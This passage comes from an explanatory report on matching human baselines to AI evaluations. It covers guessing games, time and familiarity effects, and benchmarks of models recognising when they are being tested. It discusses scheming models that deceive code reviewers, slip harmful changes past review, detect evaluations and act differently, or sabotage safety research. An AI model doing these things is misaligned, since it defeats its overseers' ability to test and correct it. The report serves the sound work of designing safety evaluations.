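Agranov and colleagues can't rule out that some of the players they labeled naive were uncertain rather than confused. The naive players changed their number 51 times on average, compared with 9 times for the others, but a person who is unsure about the opponents might also spread their choices over many numbers. The researchers also removed the quarter of their recruits who already knew the game, so the results apply only to newcomers.

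### Can time pressure make people look more rational?

Hurrying people doesn't always move them away from the equilibrium. Lindner and Sutter (2013), in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11–20 money request game*, found that players under time pressure came closer to it, perhaps by coincidence.

The structure of the game makes a coincidence plausible. Its equilibrium is a random mixture of numbers rather than a single best one. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 points. Asking for 19 gives 19 points plus a 20-point bonus if the other player asks for 20, so the two choices are equally good when the other player asks for 20 exactly 5% of the time:

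19 + 20 × 0.05 = 20

Repeating the calculation for 18, 17, 16 and 15 gives the full equilibrium.

| Number requested | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in equilibrium | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

People with plenty of time tend to choose 17, 18 or 19, which corresponds to one to three steps of reasoning. Hurried players who choose more haphazardly pick low numbers more often, so as a group they can resemble the equilibrium without calculating anything. If the scoring rule rewards closeness to equilibrium, a strict time limit could raise the human baseline even though people reason less. The depth formula has the same weakness, because it counts every low request as deep reasoning.

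### A longer test can reverse the ranking

The effect of time is easiest to see when people and AIs both work for hours. RE-Bench, published in 2024 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared AI agents with human experts on research engineering problems in machine learning, such as making a program run faster. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored far above the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they were well ahead. The agents made quick progress at first but gained less than the experts from additional time.

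The same agents would have passed a threshold of "better than human experts" on a two-hour test and missed it on an eight-hour one. RE-Bench is now out of date as a measure of AI because current models are much stronger and can work productively for far longer. If people still overtake them on such problems, they probably need much more time to do it. But whenever one side gains more from extra time, the tester's choice of time limit can still decide which side wins.

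Time and token limits on the model can matter just as much. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including addition, decoding letters and small Sudoku puzzles. Each model had 120 seconds and 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and answer combined, and exceeding either limit counted as a wrong answer. The models solved only 25% of the Sudoku puzzles on average, which Belotti and colleagues attribute mainly to the difficulty of reasoning about rows, columns and boxes at once. The token limit may also have contributed, since a model that needed 3,000 tokens to solve a puzzle would have failed even if its reasoning was sound. It didn't make the puzzles impossible, though, since GPT-5.2 solved 85% of them.

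### Models don't work harder for money

Belotti and colleagues also gave all 23 models the same tasks with different prompts, one of which offered $0.50 for each correct answer. Average accuracy was 68.6% with this offer and 68.1% when the models were told there was no payment, a difference well within the range expected by chance. Telling the models to act as human participants made no difference either.

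The paper concludes that a language model always exerts its maximum effort. This is too strong, because the paper's own tests ran the models with their adjustable "reasoning effort" set to high. A tester can change how much a model reasons through settings and token limits rather than by offering money. Paying people properly for performance is the nearest equivalent to turning up a model's reasoning effort.

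### How much computation equals an hour of human work?

Giving people and models the same time limit, though the simplest way to match them, works poorly because a model can produce thousands of words while a person reads the instructions, and a developer can run many copies at once. A model's speed also depends on its hardware, so the same model could pass on a fast server and fail on a slow one.

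Matching cost avoids some of these problems. Belotti and colleagues list a March 2026 price of $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4. At that price, an hour's pay for a crowdworker on $20 an hour would buy about 1.3 million tokens, and an hour's pay for an expert on $200 an hour would buy 13 million. A tester who replaces the crowdworkers with experts therefore also gives the AI ten times as much computation. AI scores could then rise along with human scores, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of changing the human group. Prices also vary a lot between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite cost $0.40 per million tokens, so $20 would buy 50 million.

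Comparing AI and humans at equal cost makes sense if the question is whether an AI could replace a worker, and Google DeepMind includes a cost condition in its definition of automated AI research for roughly that purpose. It makes less sense for scheming, because a model trying to deceive a reviewer would use whatever computation its deployment provides, regardless of what a human expert charges.

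Because computation is cheap, test designers also have to decide how many attempts to allow a model. In the experiment by Belotti and colleagues, the two most accurate models cost less than $0.25 for 20 attempts at a task, and the researchers assumed that a person would earn $0.25 for one correct answer. For the same money, a model could therefore make at least 20 attempts for each correct human answer. The extra attempts are an advantage in programming, where the model can test each version and keep the best. They are much less useful for getting a harmful change past a reviewer, because each rejected version might arouse suspicion. The test should allow retries only if the model could also retry in the situation the test is meant to represent.

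A better approach is to test both people and the model under several limits on time or computation and look for the point where their ranking changes. For short games, the method of Agranov and colleagues provides most of the human data in one session, since it records each person's best guess at every second. On longer tasks, testers could save and score people's work every hour. They could also run the model with several token limits and plot its scores the same way. The developer would still have to choose one limit for the threshold. The most relevant is the time and computation the model would have in the deployment that the threshold is meant to cover.

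## How much does familiarity with the task change human scores?

Familiarity can change human scores as much as pay or time limits can, partly because many people misunderstand a game the first time they see it. In one experiment in Berlin, 29% of students chose 0 in a two-player guessing game, compared with 50% of students who had first done a short warm-up.

People can be familiar with a task in four ways. They may understand its rules, have taken that particular test before, know the subject it draws on, or be used to its setting or interface. A game theorist may know the theory behind the guessing game without ever having played it, while a crowdworker who has played it five times may not understand why low numbers win. Testers can change each kind of familiarity separately by explaining the rules better, allowing practice rounds, paying people to study beforehand, or presenting the game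 as something people already do in daily life.

### Many people don't understand the game

In the two-player guessing game the lower number always wins, so 0 is the dominant strategy, yet most students and most professionals don't choose it. Chou, McConnell and colleagues, in *The control of game form recognition in experiments*, attribute this more to how the game is presented than to an inability to think strategically. They tested several versions of the instructions and found that some people didn't understand how choices led to outcomes and payoffs. When the researchers gave people a simple, equivalent game in a familiar context, they did choose the dominant strategy.

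Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020), in *The one player guessing game*, measured how common this misunderstanding is by having 80 students in Berlin play the guessing game against themselves. Each student picked two numbers and earned more the closer each was to two thirds of their average. For example, a student who picks 60 and 30 has a target of 30, so the 30 is on target and the 60 is 30 too high. Replacing the 60 with 15 moves the target to 15, and now the 30 is too high. Each such correction replaces the higher number with half the lower one, and the only pair with both numbers on target is 0 and 0.

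Students have no opponent to misjudge, so a wrong answer means they haven't worked out the game. Only 25 of the 80 students (31%) found the solution. All 80 then played against another person and were again paid based on their distance from the target. A separate group of 80 played only this two-player version.

| Group | Named 0 | Average guess | Median guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played against themselves first | 50% | 13.5 | 2 |
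| No warm-up | 29% | 27.8 | 26 |

Under this payment rule, the best reply is half the opponent's number, so a level-k player names 50 × (1/2)^k. The median guess corresponds to 0.9 steps of reasoning without the warm-up and 4.6 steps with it. A threshold set at the median student's depth would be about five times as high after the warm-up, which gave students no feedback. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner attribute most of the difference to what students worked out for themselves, because the warm-up only slightly changed their beliefs about other players.

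Twenty-five students showed they understood the game by solving its one-player version. They predicted other people's choices more accurately than the rest of the group but didn't earn significantly more. Against another person, 24 of the 25 chose 0, when a number near 9 would have earned the most.

A tester could use the one-player game as a comprehension check and drop everyone who fails, but in Berlin this would have removed more than two thirds of the sample. If the tester keeps them, the baseline may be low because people misread an economist's instructions. It would then be a poor measure of how hard it is to fool an engineer who reviews code, since that engineer understands the job well. Giving both people and models clearer instructions, with a few worked examples, would prevent some of the misreading without changing who is in the sample.

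### What practice teaches

Guesses fall quickly when people play several rounds. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), groups of 15 to 18 people played four rounds and saw every guess and the target after each one. In the four groups that played with the usual multiplier of 2/3, median guesses fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last.

The players had not necessarily learned to reason further ahead. The table shows one group's results, with the median player's depth of reasoning calculated in two ways.

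| Round | Average guess | Median guess | Depth, starting from 50 | Depth, starting from the last round's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.4 | 33 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 26.5 | 20 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 8 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

The usual formula assumes that players start from 50. After the first round they have a better starting point, because they have seen what the group actually did. A player in the fourth round who starts from 16.7 and takes two steps arrives at 7.4 without any deeper thought than before. (In the first round there is no earlier average, so both columns start from 50.)

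Across all four groups, two steps remained the most common depth in every later round, and Nagel rejected the idea that practice makes people reason more and more deeply. She preferred a simpler explanation, that people who guessed too high last time aim lower relative to the previous average, and people who guessed too low aim higher. On average, 73% of adjustments fit this rule. Practice may still have deepened some people's reasoning a little, since the share taking three or more steps grew from 19% in the second round to 33% in the fourth.

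If a tester takes human scores from the fourth round and gives the AI only the rules, the people have information that the AI lacks. The AI should see the same record of earlier rounds. The tester should also measure depth of reasoning from the previous round's average. Otherwise, the tester will mistake the effect of the group's shared history for reasoning ability.

People can also learn without seeing any results, as the Berlin warm-up suggests. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner call this introspective learning and trace the idea to *"Learning" with no feedback in a competitive guessing game* (Weber, 2003). *Meaningful learning and transfer of learning in games played repeatedly without feedback* (Rick and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people who practiced without feedback learned to rule out bad choices step by step and carried this over to new games with a similar structure,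 while people who practiced with feedback typically didn't. Asking players to explain their choices had much the same effect as withholding the results, which suggests that both make people think harder about the game.

Practice rounds are therefore a better warm-up for a test of general strategic reasoning if participants don't see the results. Showing the results is better for measuring how well people can learn to predict one particular group, which is closer to what a scheming model would have to do to predict its overseers.

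Players also have to work out how experienced their opponents are. *Competing Against Experienced and Inexperienced Players* (Slonim, 2005) reports that newcomers at first played the same way regardless of their rivals' experience. They soon learned to take that experience into account, and the experienced players earned more. Whenever new players joined, guesses stopped moving toward the equilibrium. This makes sense because numbers that win among experienced players are too low to win among beginners.

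Experienced players may give up a certain win when they think they are facing a beginner. Rampal (2016), in *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, studied people who understood the winning strategy in a turn-based game. They abandoned it more often, in pursuit of a higher payoff, when they learned that their opponent was inexperienced or inferred it from the opponent's play. Counting departures from the winning strategy as mistakes would rank these players below people who follow it mechanically.

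Practice helps some people more than others. *Cognitive ability and learning to play equilibrium* (Gill and Prowse, 2013) found that when people repeatedly played a number-choosing game, those with higher cognitive ability chose numbers closer to equilibrium and converged to it more often. Extra rounds could therefore raise a threshold based on the best players more than a threshold based on the average player.

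### Participants who have seen the test before

Crowdworkers can take part in many studies, and researchers reuse popular games and puzzles, so an online sample may include people who already know the answer. When Agranov and colleagues asked recruits about the guessing game, a quarter knew it.

The Berlin results give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that a quarter of a sample has had some earlier exposure that helps as much as the warm-up did. The share naming 0 would then be

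0.75 × 28.75% + 0.25 × 50% = 34%

instead of 29%, and the average guess would fall from 27.8 to 24.2. If that quarter had read the solution and all named 0, the share would rise to 47% and the average would fall to 20.9. The sample would look considerably more strategic, though nobody in it reasoned any better than before.

General experience with experiments seems to matter less. Economists compared people who had taken part in many laboratory studies with first-timers and found no difference in how the two groups played a single round of the guessing game. In a trust game, however, the experienced participants were less trusting and less trustworthy.

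A tester can ask people whether they know the game and exclude those who do. Some will lie to keep their place, and excluding the rest changes the population by removing more people who studied economics, since they are more likely to have met the game in class. It's safer to report scores both with and without the people who say they know the game. A tester can also change the game so that a remembered answer no longer works. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner point out that some of their students may have learned only the shortcut "play zero", and that a game whose equilibrium is at the other end of the scale, or in the middle, would reveal this.

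### Do soccer and chess skills carry over into the laboratory?

Economists have used evidence from soccer and chess to debate whether professionals' skill carries over to abstract games that look nothing like their work.

A penalty kick is a simple strategic game. If a kicker always shoots left, goalkeepers will soon always dive that way, so the kicker has to mix the two sides unpredictably, in proportions the goalkeeper can't exploit. Game theorists call this *minimax* play. Most people find it hard because their choices follow patterns. In an abstract for the University of East Anglia's *11th Annual Behavioural Game Theory Workshop* (2025), Toshihiko Hirasawa analyzes more than 5,000 people who each played such a game 30 times during an online course, and finds that their choices depended on their earlier ones.

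In 2008, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that Spanish soccer professionals played close to minimax in laboratory card games, while students did not. This suggested that skill gained in professional soccer carries over even to a test that doesn't resemble a penalty kick. Two years later, Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley tested poker professionals, bridge players and American soccer professionals, and found that none of these groups played minimax.

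John Wooders then reanalyzed the data on the Spanish players. They tended to play a card too often in one half of the experiment and too rarely in the other, so their totals came out close to the ideal. For example, a player who should choose a card 40% of the time might choose it 50% of the time in the first half and 30% in the second. The overall rate would be correct, but an opponent who noticed the change could exploit it. On these measures, the students came closer to minimax than the professionals. This seriously weakens the case for transfer, since the patterns appear in the same data that had been used to support it.

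The dispute about chess players concerns the *centipede game*. Two players take turns to stop or pass. Each pass makes the pot larger, but whoever stops gets the bigger share. On the last turn, a player earns more by stopping. The other player should foresee this and stop one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player should stop immediately. In 2009, Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that chess players often did so, but in 2011 Levitt, List and Sally Sadoff found that they almost never did.

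Levitt, List and Sadoff also tested chess players on a cleaner measure of the same skill, a race to 100. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner describe a shorter version, in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever reaches 60 wins. A player who leaves the total at 49 is sure to win, because the opponent must raise it to between 50 and 59, and the player can then reach 60. The same is true of 38, 27, 16 and 5, so the first player should open with 5. Many chess players solved the race to 100, but those who did were no more likely than the others to stop at once in the centipede game.

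The race is better evidence of ability than the centipede game because its solution works against any opponent. In the centipede game, passing can be sensible for a player who expects the other player to pass as well. Chess players can evidently reason backward, but a tester who used only the centipede game could easily miss it.

Husnain Ahmad, in another abstract for the University of East Anglia workshop, tests whether the setting explains why experts follow the theory in the field but not in the laboratory. Students played a game modeled on penalty kicks, some with no context, some with a written description and some with videos. Strikers given context played closer to the theory as a group. Individually, however, those given the written description were more likely to depart from it than those without context, and those shown videos were about as likely. The improvement came mainly from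 students who were good at imagining sporting situations, whose play became much more consistent with the theory when they were shown videos.

The setting may therefore help people who already have the relevant skill and do little for anyone else. If so, the gap between professionals and laypeople will be wider on a realistic test than on an abstract one. According to the slides for *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, equilibrium predictions are often accurate when players have learned from similar games how others respond, as tennis players at Wimbledon have. A negotiator or fraud investigator can use little of that kind of experience on an unlabeled table of payoffs. Testers who recruit such people should give them and the AI exactly the same recognizable situation.

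### Paying experts to prepare

Researchers who want a strong baseline can also refresh people's knowledge of the subject before the test. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal*, for a test of how well AI models design machine learning experiments and interpret the results. They recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, from organizations such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford, and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. While preparing, they saw only a brief summary of their problem.

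At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks under the same conditions as the models. The experts and models proposed experiments, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code without being told whether it was working for a person or a model. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computation on one chip or 120 hours in total.

This design reduces differences in familiarity. A model has absorbed much of the published literature during training, while an expert may not have read about a particular topic for years. The preparation narrows that gap, though nobody can read in 16 hours what a model has read in training. Because an AI does the programming, experts don't lose time to unfamiliar software, but this could hold back people who think best while writing their own code. Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign that models did worse under this arrangement than when one model did everything,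 but that result may not apply to people.

The comparison is also uneven in other ways. The expert baseline for each task is the best human attempt, while a model's result is its average over six attempts, which favors the people. If three equally skilled experts try a task and their scores follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. But the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, although many researchers now do so at work. The baseline therefore represents unaided experts and might be too low for deciding whether a model can outdo a research team that uses AI.

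The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, still beat this baseline. The experts used 2.3 times as much computation for running experiments to reach comparable scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of their attempts cost about 30 times as much. Since the experts had time to prepare, a lack of recent reading is a poor explanation for why they did worse.

The study can't show how much the preparation helped, because every expert received it. A tester could find out by randomly assigning half the experts to start without it. For strategic reasoning, the equivalent would be giving negotiators the case file a few days in advance, or players a short course in game theory. Both would probably raise scores, but the course would also bring laypeople closer to domain experts.

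### Games that a model may have read about

Economists have published papers on the guessing game for more than 30 years, and most of the papers explain the solution. A model trained on them may name 0 by recalling the published solution. Gavin Kader, also at the University of East Anglia workshop, reports that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 often matched or exceeded human performance in three classic games from behavioral economics. Scores on classic games alone can't show whether a model worked out the answer or recalled it, though Kader's result may well reflect real ability.

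Testers can look for recall by rewording a game while keeping its structure, as Trencsenyi and colleagues did with the two-player version. If a model's score drops, the model may have relied on familiar phrases. But rewording changes human scores too, as Chou and colleagues found, so testers need to measure both drops. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 70% on the reworded game, and people who have never seen either version score 50% on the original and 40% on the new one. About 10 points of the model's drop could come from the new version being harder, and the other 10 would suggest recall. A model whose score doesn't drop may still have recognized the game despite the new wording, as a game theorist would.

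Changing the numbers is a stronger test. In three of Nagel's groups, the target was 4/3 of the average instead of 2/3, so guesses moved up. The median first guess was 66, almost exactly one step of reasoning from 50. By the second round the best choice was 100, and the share of players who chose it rose from 16% in that round to 68% in the fourth. A model that has memorized "the answer is 0" would do badly in this version, but the tester has to score guesses by their distance from the actual target. Everyone naming 0 is still an equilibrium of the changed game, so a rule based on equilibrium play would reward the memorized answer.

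Players can rely less on recall when a game is entirely new. Shadarevian and colleagues generated their games by computer. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote each task from scratch, required that known solutions to similar problems wouldn't simply carry over, and kept the tasks private. Keeping tasks private protects future tests but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a task is fair. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build, and an expert who has attempted one can no longer be tested as a newcomer to it.

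An untrained person is a poor match for a model on a published game, because the model may have studied the solution. Someone who has taken a course in game theory is a closer match. On a new game, neither side knows the answer, but the model still brings everything it has read about strategy in general. Whether that advantage is unfair depends on the purpose of the test. A psychologist comparing how people and models learn would try to remove it. For a safety threshold it should stay, because a model that tries to deceive a reviewer can use whatever it knows about strategy. Having memorized the answer to the guessing game wouldn't help it deceive the reviewer, so that is the kind of familiarity testers most need to remove, from both the human sample and the model's score.

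## Who can be the human comparison for an AI's knowledge of its own situation?

For evaluation awareness, the best human comparison is probably AI engineers who read the same transcripts as the model. Many other questions about an AI's situation have no natural human comparison, because when a person answers them, they become questions about the person. Someone in a laboratory study can answer "Are you being tested?" because they signed a consent form, while a model has to work out the answer from the text it is given. The correct answer to "Do you need sleep?" is yes for a person and no for an AI.

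Researchers can deal with this problem in four ways.

| Design | What the human score measures | Who fits |
|---|---|---|
| People answer for the model, using documents about it | How much a reader can infer from the documents | AI engineers, or security staff from another company |
| People answer parallel questions about themselves | Human self-knowledge or suspicion | Laypeople for general questions, professionals for covert tests at work |
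| People classify the same transcripts as the model | Skill at spotting signs of a test | AI engineers, with laypeople as a lower reference point |
| No human group; the task defines success | Whether the model knows enough to get something done | Nobody takes the test, but security staff can help define it |

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can work out who reads its output. Under the first design, they would give people the model's instructions, its list of tools and its public documentation, and ask them the same question. Laypeople's answers would mostly show whether they can follow the technical language. The developer's security staff would also be a poor choice, because they may have set up the monitoring and already know the answer. Even with suitable people, the comparison is uneven, because they have the documents open while the model may rely on what it learned in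 training.

With parallel questions, a tester asks a person and a model the same question, each about itself. For example, the tester might ask both which problems they expect to solve, then check whether they solve them. This compares how well each knows itself, but it doesn't show whether the model knows enough about its monitors to get past them.

### The human groups in AwarenessBench

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. Each person received a flat $70 for answering 153 questions, which took up to five hours. The engineers averaged 66.7 out of 100, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9.

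These totals are weak evidence of situational awareness in the sense that matters for scheming. AwarenessBench counts causal reasoning, planning and recognizing harmful requests as situational awareness, and WGSR-Bench similarly uses the term for awareness of a battlefield. Only one AwarenessBench test, "stage judgement", concerns the model's own situation. The test-taker reads a text and decides whether a model would encounter it in training, testing or deployment.

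On these 20 questions the median model outscored all three human groups. The researchers say it did so on no other ability, but they also report that it beat the best human group on social awareness as a whole. These two claims are hard to reconcile. The stage judgement result is still plausible. An IT engineer may never have seen the data that developers use to train a language model, so people who build such models could do much better.

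Li, Xu and colleagues dropped two other abilities from the human test because the questions didn't transfer to people. One was whether a model understands the limits that come with being software. The other was whether it gives stable answers about its preferences, such as its favorite ice cream flavor, when asked ten times in separate sessions, but a person would remember the first answer.

They also gave every human group a score of 100% for recognizing one's own writing and for spotting misuse, without testing the 36 participants on either. In a pilot study, all three participants had answered every such question correctly, but three people are too few to establish a perfect score. A person can also often remember having written a text, which a model with no memory of earlier sessions can't do.

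### How a model gets a score for evaluation awareness

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The transcripts included chats and longer sessions in which a model used tools, mostly for coding. After each transcript, the model being tested answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction came from a test suite or a production setting. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation.

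The researchers then calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses gets about half of the 413 × 333 = 137,529 possible pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors, and all three companies have since released stronger ones.

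AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the transcripts. Asking about evaluations may suggest the idea to a model and make it rate every transcript as more likely to be a test, but if all scores rise equally, the ranking stays the same. The ranking could still change if the question raises scores more for ambiguous real conversations than for obvious tests.

A person could get the same kind of score. For someone who gives a single yes-or-no answer per transcript,

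AUROC = (share of evaluations recognized + share of real use recognized) / 2

A reader who recognizes 90% of the evaluations but mistakes 40% of the real transcripts for tests scores (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75. Letting people rate their suspicion from 0 to 100 would probably raise the score, since a scale can separate strong suspicion from weak suspicion. People and models should therefore answer in the same format.

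### How the questions change the score

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues wrote or collected 20 questions and, for each model, searched for the combination of up to five that worked best on a sample of the transcripts. Tailoring the questions this way raised the AUROC by as much as 0.08 over using one fixed set for every model, although three of the six models compared gained nothing. The best and worst of the 12 models differed by only 0.13.

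Wording had a large effect on some answers. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind certain software and business tasks, it classified at most 5% of them as measuring a model's performance. When they asked whether the same tasks came from a test suite, it said yes at least 89% of the time. Both answers are defensible because a benchmark can consist of practical work.

People would probably be sensitive to the wording too, and their background would affect how they read the evidence. One transcript contains a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and a note that someone will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note about grading as clear evidence of a test, but GPT-5.4 classified the task as real, on the grounds that ordinary work also gets reviewed. An AI engineer might reason like the first two models and an office worker like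 the third.

If testers choose the best questions for each model, they should do the same for each human group. Otherwise the model gets a test fitted to its strengths while people get a generic one. Testers should also leave the transcripts they used to choose the questions out of the final score.

### How the source of the transcripts changes the score

The model that wrote the replies in a real conversation also affects whether the conversation looks real. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues took real coding sessions from six models and had each model judge all of them. On average, the judges gave sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 an evaluation score of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT models and 0.60 for Gemini models. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

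The difference came mainly from writing style. When the researchers kept the users' opening requests but had the judges write their own replies, the requests originally sent to Claude looked most like tests. A benchmark whose real transcripts come mostly from Claude would therefore be easier than one with more Gemini transcripts. A statistical correction for this effect raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07.

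The source of the transcripts would probably shift human scores too, perhaps by a different amount. Someone who uses one chatbot every day may find its style natural and another's artificial. Each model in EvalDetectBench also judged evaluation transcripts that contained its own replies, but people have no such transcripts. A human group therefore has to read a particular model's transcripts, and its score is comparable only with a model's score on the same transcripts.

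### Who should read the transcripts?

Crowdworkers can read AI transcripts, but they often disagree about them. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 Prolific workers judged 300 transcripts of AI agents for persuasion, coercion and similar behavior. Each transcript took 10 to 40 minutes, and the workers earned at least £12.71 an hour. When two people rated the same transcript, their answers to one set of questions matched 68% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.27 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Deciding whether a transcript comes from a test is a different task, but it also requires close reading of long technical texts.

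Combining several readers would reduce noise and make the baseline harder to beat. If each reader is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five readers is right 84% of the time. The tester has to say whether the model must beat one reader or the panel.

Reading all 746 transcripts in EvalDetectBench once would take 311 hours and cost about £3,950, at 25 minutes per transcript and the wage above. Five readings would cost almost £20,000, and AI engineers would charge far more. A random sample of 100 transcripts would be more realistic.

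Testers could borrow the format of *OSynth* (2026). Professionals who work with meeting transcripts saw two excerpts of similar length, one from a real meeting and one written by a language model, and tried to pick the artificial one. The researchers replaced the speakers' names with generic labels so that participants couldn't use the names as clues, and provided three practice trials with immediate feedback.

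Practice matters even more for evaluation transcripts, because most people have never seen a safety test, while a model may have read about many. AI engineers need less practice, which makes them the closest match. Those who have worked on one of the benchmarks would recognize it, so testers should exclude them. Security staff are also suitable if they read logs of what AI agents do. General experience of computer security probably helps less, since it doesn't teach people what an ordinary request to a chatbot looks like.

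Engineers' scores could also reveal flaws in the tests. If a model reliably recognizes evaluations that experienced engineers mistake for real use, the transcripts contain some cue that the engineers missed.

### Tests that resemble real work

A high score can come from implausible tests as well as from an able model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute separated two things that can make a model suspect it is being tested. One is the environment, such as a simulated user who writes oddly or a software tool that returns fake-looking results. The other is the task, which may be more dramatic than anything a model normally does.

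Souly and colleagues took records of their own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, summarized the tasks, and ran them again in a simulated environment. A model then saw one real and one simulated transcript and had to pick which one was the evaluation. With the tasks matched, the best Claude model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance.

The models did much better when the simulation gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Their explanations often mentioned that the situation was unusually sensitive and high-stakes. A layperson who knows nothing about AI might notice that too. Testers should therefore report human scores on matched and unmatched tasks separately, because a high score on the unmatched ones may show only that people recognize an unlikely story.

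*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that making tests more realistic can make them harder for newer models to recognize. Each model saw a staged safety audit alongside a real conversation and chose the one that seemed more realistic. GPT-5.5 chose the real conversation in 99% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. The researchers then generated several versions of each step in the audit, improved them with the model's own feedback and kept the most realistic. Accuracy fell to 94% for GPT-5.5 and 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

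All of these experiments ask the model directly. Ahlqvist and colleagues think such results are probably close to an upper limit on evaluation awareness, while the rate at which models mention unprompted that they might be in a test is a lower limit. In the tests by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. A preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% without and 17.1% with. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

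### How often do people notice a deception?

People in psychology experiments can serve as a comparison for an AI's unprompted suspicion, because researchers often mislead them. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, found deception in 63 of the 117 studies that one leading social psychology journal published in 2002.

Studies report widely different levels of suspicion among their participants. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, 275 mock jurors discussed a case in a simulated online chat. Afterwards, 14.5% thought the chat was simulated, and another 24% thought that the other jurors were working for the researchers or had received a different version of the case. By contrast, *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others* reports that 32 of 38 participants were entirely unaware that the stranger they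 could win money for didn't exist, while five had been suspicious but unsure.

The typical rate of suspicion among participants is hard to know because few researchers report one. The Association for Psychological Science describes a review of 1,130 social psychology studies from 2000 to 2022, in which 75% used deception but only 12% reported checking for suspicion. *The True Deceiver* (1966) had already found the same gap in earlier research. Participants also don't always admit what they know, so the reported rates may be too low.

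Economists effectively ban deception in their experiments, partly because they worry that people who expect it will second-guess the instructions. If they are right, psychology students would be a more suspicious comparison group than economics students. But the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a study of more than 600 people, by Krasnow and colleagues, in which earlier experience of deception didn't predict suspicion. The study contained no deception, so any suspicion was a false alarm. A human baseline needs cases without deception, because otherwise a person who distrusts everything would get a perfect score.

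Suspicion doesn't necessarily change behavior either. According to *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, several studies have found that suspicious participants behave as if the deception had worked. A model may likewise recognize a test without changing its behavior, so its detection score alone can't show whether it will behave differently in real use.

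The parallel with evaluation awareness is loose because the model has to determine whether it is being tested at all. These participants already know they are in an experiment and suspect a particular lie.

### Doctors and disguised patients

Doctors sometimes face almost the same problem as the model, because researchers send them actors trained to pose as patients to see how they work when they don't know they are being tested. In *Fielding incognito standardised patients as 'known' patients in a controlled trial*, trainee doctors detected the actor in 74 of 287 visits, or 26%. The main giveaways were flaws in the patient records and the acting, which correspond to the environment in an AI evaluation.

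Other studies found much lower rates. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* cites three reports with a rate of about 3%. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, researchers in China counted the rate as zero because no doctor voiced suspicion, though a doctor could have been suspicious and said nothing.

Even if the trainees never suspected a real patient, a 26% detection rate would give an AUROC of (0.26 + 1) / 2 = 0.63 under the yes-or-no formula. A 3% rate would give at most about 0.52. The weakest model in EvalDetectBench scored 0.76, but this doesn't mean it is better than doctors at noticing tests, because the researchers asked it about every transcript. Doctors who had to rate every patient for signs of acting would probably catch more actors.

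Doctors also remember thousands of real patients, whereas a model usually has no memory of its earlier conversations, but the model may have read a published description of the test it is taking. The actors usually present ordinary complaints, while a test for sabotage often has to put the model in a rare situation.

### Knowing one's own abilities

A schemer also has to judge its own skill, for example whether it could hide a change from a reviewer. People make a similar judgment when they decide whether to attempt something hard. AwarenessBench measures this kind of self-knowledge with difficult science questions. In one test, people and models state their confidence in each answer. Someone who claims 80% confidence on a group of questions and gets 60% right is off by 20 percentage points. The score depends only on how closely confidence matches accuracy, so a person who gets every question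 wrong and reports 0% confidence gets a perfect score.

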